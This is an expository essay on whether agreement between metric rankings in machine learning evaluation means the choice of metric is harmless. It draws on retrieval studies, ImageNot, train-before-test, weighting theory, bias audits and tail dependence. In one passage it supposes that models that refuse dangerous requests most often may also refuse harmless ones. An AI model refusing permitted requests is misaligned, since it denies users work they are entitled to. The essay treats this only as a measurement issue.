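# When agreement between rankings hides disagreement about the cases that matter

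## The argument from agreement between rankings

Machine learning researchers usually evaluate a system by running it on a test and using a metric, a rule that turns the system's behaviour into a numerical score. Ordering several systems by their scores gives a ranking. Almost every test can be scored with more than one metric, and the metrics can measure different abilities. For a medical classifier, one might measure how well it separates sick patients from healthy ones, and another how accurate its probabilities are. A researcher who reports only one metric should therefore explain the choice. A common explanation is that the choice makes no difference, because the other metrics would put the systems in nearly the same order.

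Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Metrics A and B place the tested systems in the same order, or nearly the same.
2. So a choice between systems made with A is the choice B would give.
3. So it does not matter whether an evaluator uses A or B.

Without further premises, the argument from agreement is valid only when the two rankings are identical and the choice is whichever system ranks first. If the rankings are nearly identical, the few differences may be at the top. The choice may also depend on something other than order, such as whether a score meets a threshold. Finally, the conclusion is about using A or B in general, but the evidence comes from one set of systems on one test.

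### Measuring agreement

This literature mostly uses two coefficients, both of which range from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) to 1 (the orders are identical). Suppose metrics A and B rank five models and differ only about which of the top two is better.

| Model | Place under A | Place under B | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
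| R | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation computed on places instead of scores. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's places in the two rankings and n is the number of systems. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Five models make ten pairs. A and B agree on nine and disagree on one, P against Q, so τ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The share of pairs ordered the same way is (τ + 1)/2, here 90%. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same two rankings, so a rho of 0.9 in one paper and a tau of 0.8 in another may reflect the same level of agreement.

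If A and B agree on the order of the top two models but reverse S and T instead, rho is still 0.9 and tau is still 0.8, even though A and B now rank the same model first. Neither coefficient depends on where in the order a disagreement falls or on the size of the scores. If B is a failure rate, dividing every model's rate by a hundred changes neither coefficient.

### Whether the orders match at all

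The opening premise is an empirical claim, and whether it holds can depend on which metrics are compared, even on the same predictions. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, compares metrics on 48 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, two measures of how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones, rank the models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.949 on fairly balanced datasets and 0.917 on imbalanced ones. For ROC-AUC and expected calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, the corresponding correlations are only 0.166 and 0.087.

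*The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) describes building models to predict how drugs change gene activity, for a contest whose official scoring weights the researchers did not yet have. They scored their models with a reasonable stand-in and concluded that a simple linear model was the strongest. When they later used the official weights, which emphasise the genes whose activity a drug changes, the ranking reversed almost entirely.

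A defender of the argument can accept both results, since those pairs of metrics produce different rankings and the argument never applied to them. The harder dispute is about pairs whose rankings match.

### Three uses

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, offers an early example of treating metrics as redundant. Retrieval metrics give credit for relevant documents, and most reduce that credit for documents further down the list, using a rule called the discount function. Precision at 10 (P@10) counts the first ten positions equally and ignores the rest. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) reduces credit slowly, with the logarithm of the position. Rank-biased precision (RBP) reduces it geometrically, assuming that a user continues to the next result with a fixed probability p. In average precision (AP), the discount depends on which documents higher up are relevant.

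The curves for these metrics look very different. In *Are Evaluation Metrics Identical With Binary Judgements?*, Shokouhi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2009) checked how often the difference changes which of two lists scores higher. They took all 1,024 possible lists of ten results, with each result either relevant or not, and compared the lists in all 523,776 pairs. For every two metrics, they counted the share of pairs in which both gave the higher score to the same list. With all lists equally likely, DCG and AP agreed on 95% of pairs, while P@10 and RBP with p = 0.5 agreed on only 60%. They then weighted the lists by how often real search engines had produced them, using 232 systems from two rounds of the long-running retrieval evaluation campaign TREC. Agreement rose to 98% for DCG and AP and to 86% for P@10 and RBP.

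Ties seem to account for part of the remaining disagreement. P@10 cannot separate two lists with the same number of relevant documents, which was the case for about 18% of the pairs. When the researchers ignored score differences below 0.01, agreement between P@10 and DCG on equally likely lists rose from 75% to 93%. Results for longer lists supported the thesis less. With 1,000 results per list and realistic weights, but no allowance for small differences, DCG and P@10 agreed on 70% of pairs.

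Shokouhi and colleagues conclude that in many cases changing the discount is likely to leave an experiment's outcome the same, because most disagreements fall on lists that real search engines hardly ever return. This conclusion covers only a handful of metrics with yes-or-no relevance judgements. It also depends heavily on the weighting, which makes a strange list count for little in the agreement rate because it is rare. That is appropriate for measuring the average quality of search, but it doesn't resolve concerns about the strange lists themselves.

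A milder use of the argument is to justify reporting one leaderboard out of several. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) tested 51 models on 101 datasets. The models predict a whole probability distribution for some quantity and are graded largely with proper scoring rules, which a forecaster optimises on average by reporting their true beliefs. The researchers combined the results across datasets in two ways. One ranks the models on each dataset and averages their places. The other averages standardised scores, which preserves the size of the gaps between models. The two orders correlate at about 0.97 on average across the benchmark's metrics, with a low of 0.81 for a calibration statistic. Because of this agreement, the paper prints only the leaderboards built from average places and puts the rest on its website.

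This matters little, since a doubtful reader can look up the other version. The researchers also counted how often each model came first, or in the top three, under both methods. That was a sensible precaution, because a correlation of 0.99 cannot show which of the two leading models comes first. Swapping the top two of 51 models lowers rho by less than 0.0001, and on the continuous ranked probability score, the rule behind the paper's first leaderboard, the two leading models have average places of 8.72 and 8.73.

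Landsgesell and colleagues do not extend the argument to the scoring rules themselves. Their main finding is that the order of models changes with the rule, and they cite a 2013 study by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers in which rankings from two proper scoring rules correlated at only 0.15.

The argument is most useful where it saves money, as in testing AI agents. An agent here is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardised comparison of agents, cost roughly $40,000 for nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved, which removes 44–70% of the tasks.

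Across eight benchmarks, the best methods for picking tasks kept rho between 0.90 and 0.96, even for agents whose scaffolds were absent from the data used to pick the tasks. The lowest tau among these methods was 0.80, which means that nine in ten pairs were ordered correctly. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the tasks in the short test also count towards the full score. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. The share of variation in full scores that the short test explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on unseen scaffolds and to 0.54 under random splits of the agents. On one web-navigation benchmark, this measure fell below zero, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent, while rho stayed above 0.90.

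Ndzomga concludes from this that most practical uses, including choosing a model, need only the ranking. He reserves full runs for setting up a benchmark, for watching for drift and for major transitions in capability. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, make the weaker claim that good comparisons are often more useful than exact scores. They warn against using their small question sets on models far better or worse than the ones used to build the set, since such a model may pass or fail every question. The small sets are therefore least dependable for a model that is much better than its predecessors.

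*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) drew a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It compared four ways of shortening a test, including choosing items at random, on 70 benchmarks. Their average rank correlation with the full test was 0.930 when they kept a fifth of the items and 0.969 when they kept half. Because the order is so easy to preserve, the paper judges the methods mainly by their errors in the score.

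### From the same order to the same choice

*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) tests the assumption that a ranking is enough for selecting a model. It studies methods that predict, from text alone, which vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) will do best on a new task. Earlier work judged these methods by how well they predict the ranking of the models. An alternative measure is regret, the accuracy a user loses by taking the method's pick instead of the best model. The two measures can disagree because a method can rank most models correctly and still put a mediocre one first. In comparisons between two methods, two customary ranking scores disagreed with regret about which was better 25.7% and 43.1% of the time, the second rate being close to chance. The mean losses were 3.32 and 2.46 percentage points of accuracy.

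The reliability of a ranking also depends on what is being ranked. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in agent scores into lasting differences between the things ranked and everything else that can change their order. For complete systems, each a given model in a given scaffold, lasting differences made up 0.935 to 0.994 of the total. For the underlying models, the figure ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark, and even infinitely many further tasks of the same kind would add at most 0.097. A company buying a packaged agent can therefore rely on such a leaderboard, but it is often not a reliable guide to which laboratory has the better model.

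### Four meanings of "the cases that matter"

Critics say the argument from agreement fails in the cases that matter. "The cases that matter" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one is rarely evidence about another.

The cases that matter can be the few best systems. Buyers and laboratories choose among the leaders, but much of the agreement measured by a coefficient over a whole field comes from pairs of systems that any sensible metric would order correctly. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes an automatic way of grading machine-written reports, checks for this inflation by keeping only the run that each competing team had labelled its highest priority, 12 in all, which changed tau by 0.01. This is somewhat reassuring, but a weak team's highest-priority run may still be weak. A stricter check would keep only the top of the official leaderboard, as critics of using language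 models as relevance judges have done.

The cases that matter can also be rare outputs of one system. A metric that ranks systems well may be useless for separating a system's good answers from its bad ones. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) pooled about 56,000 outputs from ten translation systems and compared four automatic metrics with a checklist of whether the message got through. The pooled correlations ranged from 0.301 to 0.529. Within each of the two strongest systems they were close to zero, and with about 5,600 outputs per system, a moderate correlation would have been visible. The metrics could be used to distinguish weak systems from strong ones, but not to detect a strong system's failures. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap for research reports. The correlation with experts' preferences was 0.70 at the level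 of systems, after the researchers excluded one contested system, and 0.25 across all the individual reports.

Some rare cases come from extreme conditions in the world, such as a river flood, when the forecasting system may be working exactly as it does on any other day. Because floods are rare, two forecasting systems can earn similar average scores while differing greatly on the days when people need the forecast. For applications where errors at the far end of the range of outcomes are especially serious, Landsgesell and colleagues suggest a scoring rule that gives that end more weight.

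Finally, "the cases that matter" can mean systems near a decision threshold. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) is about choosing a software engineering agent under a cap on running costs. It checks whether the chosen agent is affordable and whether the data can separate its accuracy from that of the best affordable rival. It does not try to reproduce the full leaderboard. An agent just over the cap is excluded however well it ranks, and a small error in estimated cost can put an agent near the cap on the wrong side of it.

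The same chatbot can lead every leaderboard and work well in an emergency, but still give a dangerous instruction once in a hundred thousand replies in ordinary use.

Defenders of the argument can point to orders that survive large changes of test, as with ImageNot, an image dataset whose makers built it to differ from the standard ImageNet and found the models in the same order. Their critics mostly grant such results and contest what follows from them. The two sides part on these questions:

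- Do metrics that agree over a whole field of systems still agree about the handful at the top?
- Does the model that behaves better in a test of ordinary size also show less of a behaviour that turns up once in many thousands of outputs?
- Does the forecasting system with the best average score also give the best forecasts of floods, crashes and other extremes?
- Does the person deciding need to know which system is better, or how often the chosen one will fail?
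- Can a developer show that a new model is acceptably safe by showing that it compares well with an earlier one?

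## The case that agreement makes the choice of metric harmless

The most developed defence of rankings comes from Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies machine learning benchmarks. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which introduces his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt accepts nearly every standard complaint about benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them, models exploit quirks in the data, and scores mislead people who compare machines with humans. He is puzzled that such a faulty practice still drove a decade of real progress. He argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of a set of models carries over surprisingly well. He therefore calls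 rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

The first evidence came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers competed to classify through the 2010s. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it in 2019, the models' accuracies fell by 11% to 14%, but their order hardly changed. The new test set was meant to resemble the old one, so the result didn't show how much the data could change before the order did.

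### ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs in most other ways. Both have 1,000 categories with 1,000 training images each, but the ImageNot categories are absent from ImageNet and have little to do with one another, whereas ImageNet includes 147 kinds of dog. They took the pictures from a web crawl, keeping those whose captions came closest to a category's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong. The best model reached about 50% accuracy on ImageNot, compared with about 85% on ImageNet.

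They trained six landmark network designs from scratch on each dataset, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They knew which order to expect, so they fixed the rules in advance to avoid adjusting the training until that order appeared. Every design got the same short list of adjustable settings and the same number of training runs, and they would extend the list only if some design failed to train at all. The designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Each design also improved on AlexNet by a similar amount on both datasets, and a straight line from ImageNet accuracy to ImageNot accuracy explained 98% of the variation.

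Salaudeen and Hardt also give a reason to judge a benchmark by how it ranks models rather than by the accuracies it reports. If two copies of a benchmark have different shares of their labels replaced with random ones, accuracies on the two copies will differ, though both still measure the same ability. When a share q of the labels in a 1,000-category test is random, a model with accuracy a on the clean test scores about (1 − q)a + q/1000. With q at 40%, a model at 85% drops to 51% and a model at 60% drops to 36%. The better model stays ahead for any q below 100%. The order holds because the noise affects every model alike, a condition that the researchers state.

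The six designs span a decade, which makes them easy to rank. The order was less certain where two designs were close. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset of ten categories, ConvNeXt and its nearest rival swapped places within the margin of error. The result also does not by itself show that the choice of metric is harmless, because ImageNot changes the data but uses accuracy as the metric throughout. A defender has to add that an order robust to new data will also be robust to a new metric, and the calibration scores in *TabBioMed* suggest that it may not be.

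### The same preparation for every model

Hardt concedes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that the old stability does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks now common for language models. One reason is the way people combine many tasks into one ranking. If the combined ranking is based on each model's place on each task, for example, a weak model that lands between two leaders on one task widens the gap between them there, so adding weak models can reorder the top. The other reason is that developers train on different and mostly undisclosed text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a worse student has crammed.

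Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same practice material before each test. They did this with 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, covering language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each model and benchmark, they trained for five passes through the practice material at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

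For the models as released, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so a typical pair of benchmarks ordered 76% of model pairs the same way. After equal preparation, it was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest gains came on tests that had looked like outliers. NQ-Open, an open question-answering test, went from an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks to 0.74. In the preprint of the study, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) used a single fixed set of training settings and saw nearly the same rise, from 0.51 to 0.74, so the result does not seem to depend on how carefully those settings are tuned.

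One part of the study changes the metric, ranking models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Researchers had largely stopped using perplexity to compare models because it seemed unrelated to performance on tasks. On articles, forum posts and scientific preprints from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training, the perplexity ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings at an average tau of 0.48 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after. For base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, perplexity measured before any fine-tuning predicted the benchmark ranking afterwards at 0.78, which counts against the suspicion that fine-tuning merely creates the agreement. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51.

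Zhang and colleagues also found that the whole table of scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, is close to rank one. The table has rank one if, once each benchmark's average is subtracted from its row, every entry is the product of one number for the benchmark and one for the model. The model's number can be read as its general ability, and the benchmark's as how strongly scores on it respond to that ability. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and two benchmarks have strengths of 10 and 4. On the first benchmark, the models score 10 points below average, at the average and 10 points above it. On the second, they score 4 points below average, at the average and 4 points above it. The gaps between models differ across the benchmarks, but the order must be the same as long as the strengths are positive.

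Real tables only approximate this. Principal component analysis finds the single product pattern that accounts for the most variation. That pattern covered 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% after it, and 93% when the researchers kept only the Qwen family of models. They interpret the rest of the original variation as largely the result of differences in which tests each model had been trained for.

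If Zhang and colleagues are right, much of the apparent disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in the models' preparation rather than their ability, which strengthens the case that the choice of metric is harmless. But the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the dominant pattern rises with the computing power used in training, so a good deal of the agreement reflects large models beating tiny ones. The procedure also measures what the researchers call a model's potential, which is the right quantity for someone choosing a model to adapt. Someone about to release a model unchanged needs to know how it already behaves, and the researchers say direct testing remains the tool for that.

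### Why the weights hardly matter

An older argument from psychology applies directly to the many metrics that are weighted sums. An overall score, for example, adds up results on several tasks or checklist items using weights that somebody chose, so two evaluators who accept the same parts but weight them differently are using two metrics. The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938) that, given enough parts that correlate positively with one another, virtually any positive weights produce nearly the same result.

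Let X and Y be scores on two tasks, both rescaled to have variance 1, with correlation r. One evaluator ranks by X + 2Y and the other by 2X + Y. The covariance of the two sums is 4 + 5r, and each has variance 5 + 4r, so their correlation c is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). If scores follow a normal distribution, the evaluators rank a share arccos(c)/π of all pairs in opposite orders.

| Correlation between the two tasks | Correlation between the two metrics | Pairs in opposite orders |
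|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 7% |

The metrics agree fairly well even when the tasks are uncorrelated, a case that *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) uses as an illustration. If each task score combines a shared ability with a task-specific part, adding tasks makes the metrics agree more closely, because every weighted sum contains the same shared ability and the task-specific parts increasingly cancel. Suppose 24 tasks all correlate at 0.5, and one evaluator doubles the weight of the first twelve while another doubles the weight of the last twelve. Their metrics correlate at 0.99 and order only 4% of pairs differently.

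Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan illustrated the point in 1974 by choosing weights at random. They used five prediction problems, such as forecasting graduate students' grades from ten measures of aptitude and personality. For each problem, they set the sign of every weight so that each measure counted in the sensible direction, then drew the sizes at random 10,000 times. Dawes reports that predictions of the grades by fellow students at the same university correlated with the outcome at 0.33. The random formulas averaged 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that weights fitted by regression achieved on new data. Regression did better than equal weights at telling neurotic from psychotic patients, by 0.46 to 0.34, when it had data on 861 patients to fit the weights.

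In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, subtitled "It Don't Make No Nevermind" after a
phrase of the psychometrician Henry Kaiser, Wainer (1976) tried to calculate how much explained variance is lost by using equal weights. He considers k uncorrelated measures whose ideal weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 with equal probability, and replaces every weight with 0.5. The loss on each measure is the squared error in its weight, which averages (1/4)²/3, or 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48 of the total variance. Wainer prints k/96 because he forgot to divide his integral by the width of the interval. Three such measures would on average explain about 81% of the variance with ideal weights and 75% with equal ones. This loss is modest, but it is twice what Wainer's formula gives and less negligible than he suggested.

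Wainer requires that every part point in the right direction and that the parts correlate positively with each other. The table of 24 benchmarks comes close to meeting both conditions when the models have had equal preparation, so almost any sensible weighting of those benchmarks would rank the 61 models similarly. The second condition fails when systems that do better on one part do worse on another. If the models that refuse dangerous requests most often also refuse harmless ones most often, the ranking depends on the weight given to each kind of refusal. Something similar may explain the reversal in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, if the models that did well on most genes did badly on the few that mattered.

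Both psychologists were concerned with ranking. Wainer says that relative prediction is the most typical problem in the behavioural sciences. When critics objected that a correlation doesn't account for some mistakes doing more harm than others, Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places, for example, needs a good ranking to pick the best applicants.

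### Chasing noise

Defenders also argue that rankings built from finite tests are partly luck, so an evaluator who investigates every small disagreement between metrics will spend much of the time explaining luck. Suppose two models would answer 72% and 70% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and an evaluator tests each on its own random sample of 500. The worse model will score higher about one time in four. Two such comparisons would disagree about which model is better more than a third of the time, even though both measure the same ability with the same scoring rule.

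In psychometrics, a metric's reliability is the correlation expected between its scores on two fresh samples of items. Two metrics that measure the same thing correlate, on average, only at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both have a reliability of 0.8, their scores will correlate at 0.8 on average, even though they measure the same thing.

That is a good reason not to read much into a swap between neighbours, but one still has to check whether a given disagreement is noise. Zhang and colleagues did so for two question-answering benchmarks by rearranging the two rankings to match as closely as the confidence intervals allowed. Substantial disagreement remained when they tested the models as released, but most of it went away after equal preparation, so it came mainly from differences in preparation rather than noise.

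### A check against real outcomes

Agreement between two tests is most useful when one of them is close to what people care about. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) made such a comparison in *RehearsalBench*. They asked language models to forecast the effects of changes to a bank's telephone service, such as different staffing or a new AI voice agent. The banks were simulated from historical call records, so the true effect of each change was known. Models gave a best guess and a range meant to contain the true effect four times in five, and the score rewarded narrow ranges that contained it.

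The researchers then asked 12 models to forecast the results of 33 changes that real organisations had made, such as software teams adopting AI coding tools and government call centres altering their service. They disguised the organisations and excluded 29 combinations of model and change where the model seemed to know the result already. The models' rankings on the simulated banks and on the real changes had a Spearman's rho of 0.92. The simulation ranking picked the better forecaster of the real changes in 89% of pairs. Ranking the models by price did so in 67%, and a popular leaderboard of users' preferences in 60% of the pairs it covered, so not just any ranking would have done as well.

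This is the best kind of support the position has, since Siddiqui and Perera fixed most of their criteria for agreement before running the benchmark. But it is weaker than a rho of 0.92 suggests. Resampling the real changes gives an interval from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two of the 33, both from one American bank, lowers rho to 0.73. There was only weak evidence that the models' scores on the real changes differed (p = 0.07), and the fourth to eighth places were almost tied. Part of the agreement may also reflect how well models judge their own uncertainty, more than how well they estimate effects. The ranking also didn't reveal that every model evaluated in detail on the simulated banks overstated the rise in repeat calls caused by a voice agent about fivefold, so a manager could correctly pick the best forecaster and still get a badly wrong number from it.

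### Rankings that do not agree

So far the premise has mostly held, at least after some repair, but in some fields it fails outright. Buyers have begun to compare AI models by their scores on bias audits. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten of these audits on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. All ten audits concern stereotypes about men, women and occupations. Eight gave scores clearly different from zero. On the other two, the models nearly always gave a neutral answer.

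The eight informative audits agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.07 for the nine models that all eight could score. Eight random rankings would average 0.12. With so few models, the test could have missed weak agreement but not strong agreement. Repeating the analysis for social class bias gave much the same result. The audits agreed somewhat about age bias (W = 0.32, on seven models), but the agreement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the audits that barely separated the models.

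A defender can reply that these audits disagree only because they are noisy. On fresh items, no audit's reliability exceeded 0.57, and differences between models accounted for at most 12% of the variation in any audit's scores. Guey and colleagues anticipated this reply and added six weaker models to widen the differences between models. The reliability of one audit, which scores invented descriptions of people, rose from 0.39 to 0.71. Agreement between the audits stayed at chance, so the researchers infer that the audits measure different things.

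That inference is plausible, but the control is weaker than it looks. Of the six audits it could include, one had a reliability of 0.71, two others improved but reached only 0.22 and 0.13, and two more never gave a usable signal. Even if the audits with reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.22 measured exactly the same bias, we would expect them to correlate at only about 0.4. The audits also point in opposite directions, which is better evidence for the inference. Models describing imaginary workers kept to male stereotypes, but when forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly chose the woman. Those look like different behaviours, although a shift that affected all models equally would not change their ranking.

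A buyer cannot rely on one audit's ranking to predict the next one's, whether the audits differ because of noise or because they measure different things. Equal preparation would not help much, because fine-tuning every model on the audit's own material would remove the behaviour that a regulator wants to know about.

Agreement between metrics can also depend on a setting that seems unimportant. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers switch off one gene. Two common metrics, Precision and Overlap, both measure how closely the list of genes predicted to change most matches the list of genes that did. The evaluator sets the maximum length of these lists. With a limit of 50 genes, the two metrics' rankings of the methods agreed at a tau of 0.83.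 With a limit of 4,000, tau was 0.03. In 86.7% of the comparisons, the method with the best Precision at the longest lists was not the one with the best Precision at 50 genes. Agreement between two metrics of numerical accuracy fell much less, from 0.77 to 0.66.

The researchers trace a good part of this to an artefact. Most of the methods predict one activity profile for each switched-off gene, but the evaluation software needs many cells, so it copies the profile as many times as there are real cells. A significance test then treats the copies as independent observations. With a hundred copies and a hundred untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding any information, so 67% of all predicted effects passed as significant. Even for a baseline that predicts no effect, 69% passed. The length of the gene list used for precision depends on the number of genes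 predicted to be significant, which the copying inflates. The list used for overlap depends on the number of genes that really changed, so the copying does not affect its length.

It seems fair to say that a bug alone is no argument against the position, but an evaluator who relied on the high agreement at a limit of 50 would have missed this one. When both lists contain at least 50 significant genes, Precision and Overlap at that limit are the same formula, so much of the 0.83 came from the definitions. An evaluator who took it as evidence that the choice of metric was harmless would have applied that conclusion to settings where it was false.

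### How far the claim reaches

The most defensible version of the position is that once models have had comparable preparation, metrics built from positively related parts will rank a broad range of models in nearly the same order, so someone who only needs the order can stop worrying about how the parts are weighted. Hardt and his colleagues insist that the accuracies themselves do not carry over.

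They also make no claim about rare or extreme behaviour, and agreement between weighted sums would not be enough to support one. Suppose we take the 24 tasks that correlate at 0.5 and add a twenty-fifth item that measures some dangerous behaviour unrelated to general ability. With equal weights, the overall scores with and without the new item correlate at 0.998, so the argument from agreement implies that leaving it out is harmless. Yet even the score that includes the item has a correlation of only 0.06 with the dangerous behaviour.

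## The case that agreement says little about the extremes

A rank correlation such as tau summarises all the pairs at once, so two metrics can agree almost perfectly by that measure and still disagree completely about the extremes, or agree on the extremes and little else. Hardt and his colleagues leave extreme behaviour out of their claim, but a reader who sees a tau of 0.9 may well assume that the agreement holds there too.

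### How few pairs are at the top

Suppose metric A ranks 20 models, and metric B gives the same ranking except that the top five are in reverse order. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and only the ten pairs within the top five change order, so τ = (180 − 10)/190 = 0.895. The five models move by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places. The squares of these differences add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/7,980 = 0.970. Yet A's best model is only fifth under B, and a buyer choosing between any two of the top five would pick a different one depending on which metric they used. With 100 models and the same reversal, τ would be 0.996.

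A given tau also limits how far A's best model can fall under B. Each place it falls requires one more pair of models that A and B order differently. Among 20 models, a tau of at least 0.9 allows up to nine such pairs, so A's best model could be tenth under B. With n models, it could be last under B unless tau exceeds 1 − 4/n, which is 0.8 for 20 models and 0.96 for 100.

Those are worst cases, but real data can come close to them. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) ranks about four million pages of the English Wikipedia by five measures of how central a page is in the network of links. One measure, closeness, is high when the total distance to a page from all the pages that can reach it is small. Another, harmonic centrality, adds up the reciprocals of those distances. The two rankings have a tau of 0.92, the highest of any pair and above the 0.9 that researchers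 usually treat as equivalence, but their top 20 lists have no page in common. Harmonic centrality puts the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II first. The top of the closeness list includes an Iranian rural district, an album of dance remixes and several lists of members of parliament.

The cause is a known flaw in closeness. When few pages can reach a page, closeness adds up few distances, so an almost isolated page gets a very high score. For the 89% of pages that the main body of Wikipedia's links can reach, the two measures agree almost exactly. Pairs of these pages make up 79% of all pairs, which is enough to keep tau high even though almost isolated pages fill the top of the closeness ranking.

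In the opposite case, also from Vigna's data, rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, share 18 of their top 20 pages but have a tau of only 0.75. Much of the disagreement is among obscure pages, and tau falls to 0.31 for pages with only one or two incoming links. Vigna therefore proposes a version of tau that gives more weight to pairs near the top. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version to compare the most important components of two models.

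Siddiqui and Perera's forecasting benchmark is a milder example. The same five models led on both the simulated banks and the real changes, but the model ranked second on the simulated banks came fifth on the real changes. This may have happened by chance, since the middle places were so close.

### Extreme on both metrics

Twenty models are too few to show what happens at very high thresholds, so consider the outputs of a single system. Suppose two automatic graders, A and B, score the same million chatbot answers for harmfulness, and their scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. If a safety team reads the 10% of answers that A rates most harmful, it will see 69% of the answers in B's worst 10%. If it reads only A's worst 1%, it will see 54% of B's worst 1%, and for the worst 0.1% the share falls to 44%.

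Statisticians describe where this decline ends with the coefficient of tail dependence:

λ = lim (q → 1) P(B's score is above its q-quantile | A's score is above its q-quantile)

The q-quantile is the score that a share q of the answers fall below. For the worst 1% of answers, q is 0.99. The coefficient is the value that the overlap approaches as q approaches 1. Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that the coefficient is zero for two jointly normal scores with any correlation below 1, so the overlap shrinks toward zero even at a correlation of 0.99.

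The overlap shrinks toward zero slowly, though, so citing only the limit overstates the case. At a correlation of 0.9, the overlap is still 26% for the worst one in a million answers. For the worst 0.1%, it is 44%, compared with 0.1% if the graders were unrelated. The team can also read further down A's list. It would find 95% of the thousand answers that B rates most harmful by reading the roughly 12,500 that A rates most harmful, or 1.25% of the million.

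### Why the overlap shrinks

Gregory Lewis explained the shrinking overlap without formulas in a 2014 essay, *Why the tails come apart*. A fast serve helps a tennis player win, but the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best of their time. If we plot two correlated quantities against each other, the points form a rough ellipse, and the rightmost point of an ellipse like this is not its highest.

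Lewis explains the shape by imagining that wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. There might be ten people whose intelligence is 4 standard deviations above average and about 500 whose intelligence is 3 above. The ten will be richer on average. But the most conscientious of the 500 should be about 3.0 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, compared with 1.5 for the most conscientious of the ten. The richest person in the larger group therefore has a total of about 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for the richest in the smaller group.

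The same thing happens with the graders. An answer can reach the top of A's list partly because it is harmful in a way both graders detect and partly because it has a feature only A reacts to. Far more answers are just below the top, and some of them have a feature B reacts to.

Readers of *Why the tails come apart* on the forum LessWrong objected that this is only regression to the mean, the tendency of things that are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another, imperfectly correlated measure. Lewis also makes this connection. One commenter correctly added that the tails are not special, because a correlation falls in any narrow slice of the data. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the graders' scores correlate at about 0.65 within A's worst tenth of answers and at only about 0.15 within the middle tenth.

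Mathematically, there is no particular reason for metrics to stop agreeing at the top. If anything, they agree more in the top tenth than in the middle. A coefficient calculated over the whole range is therefore the wrong measure of agreement within any narrow part of it, and people who choose models or investigate harmful answers mostly act on a narrow part.

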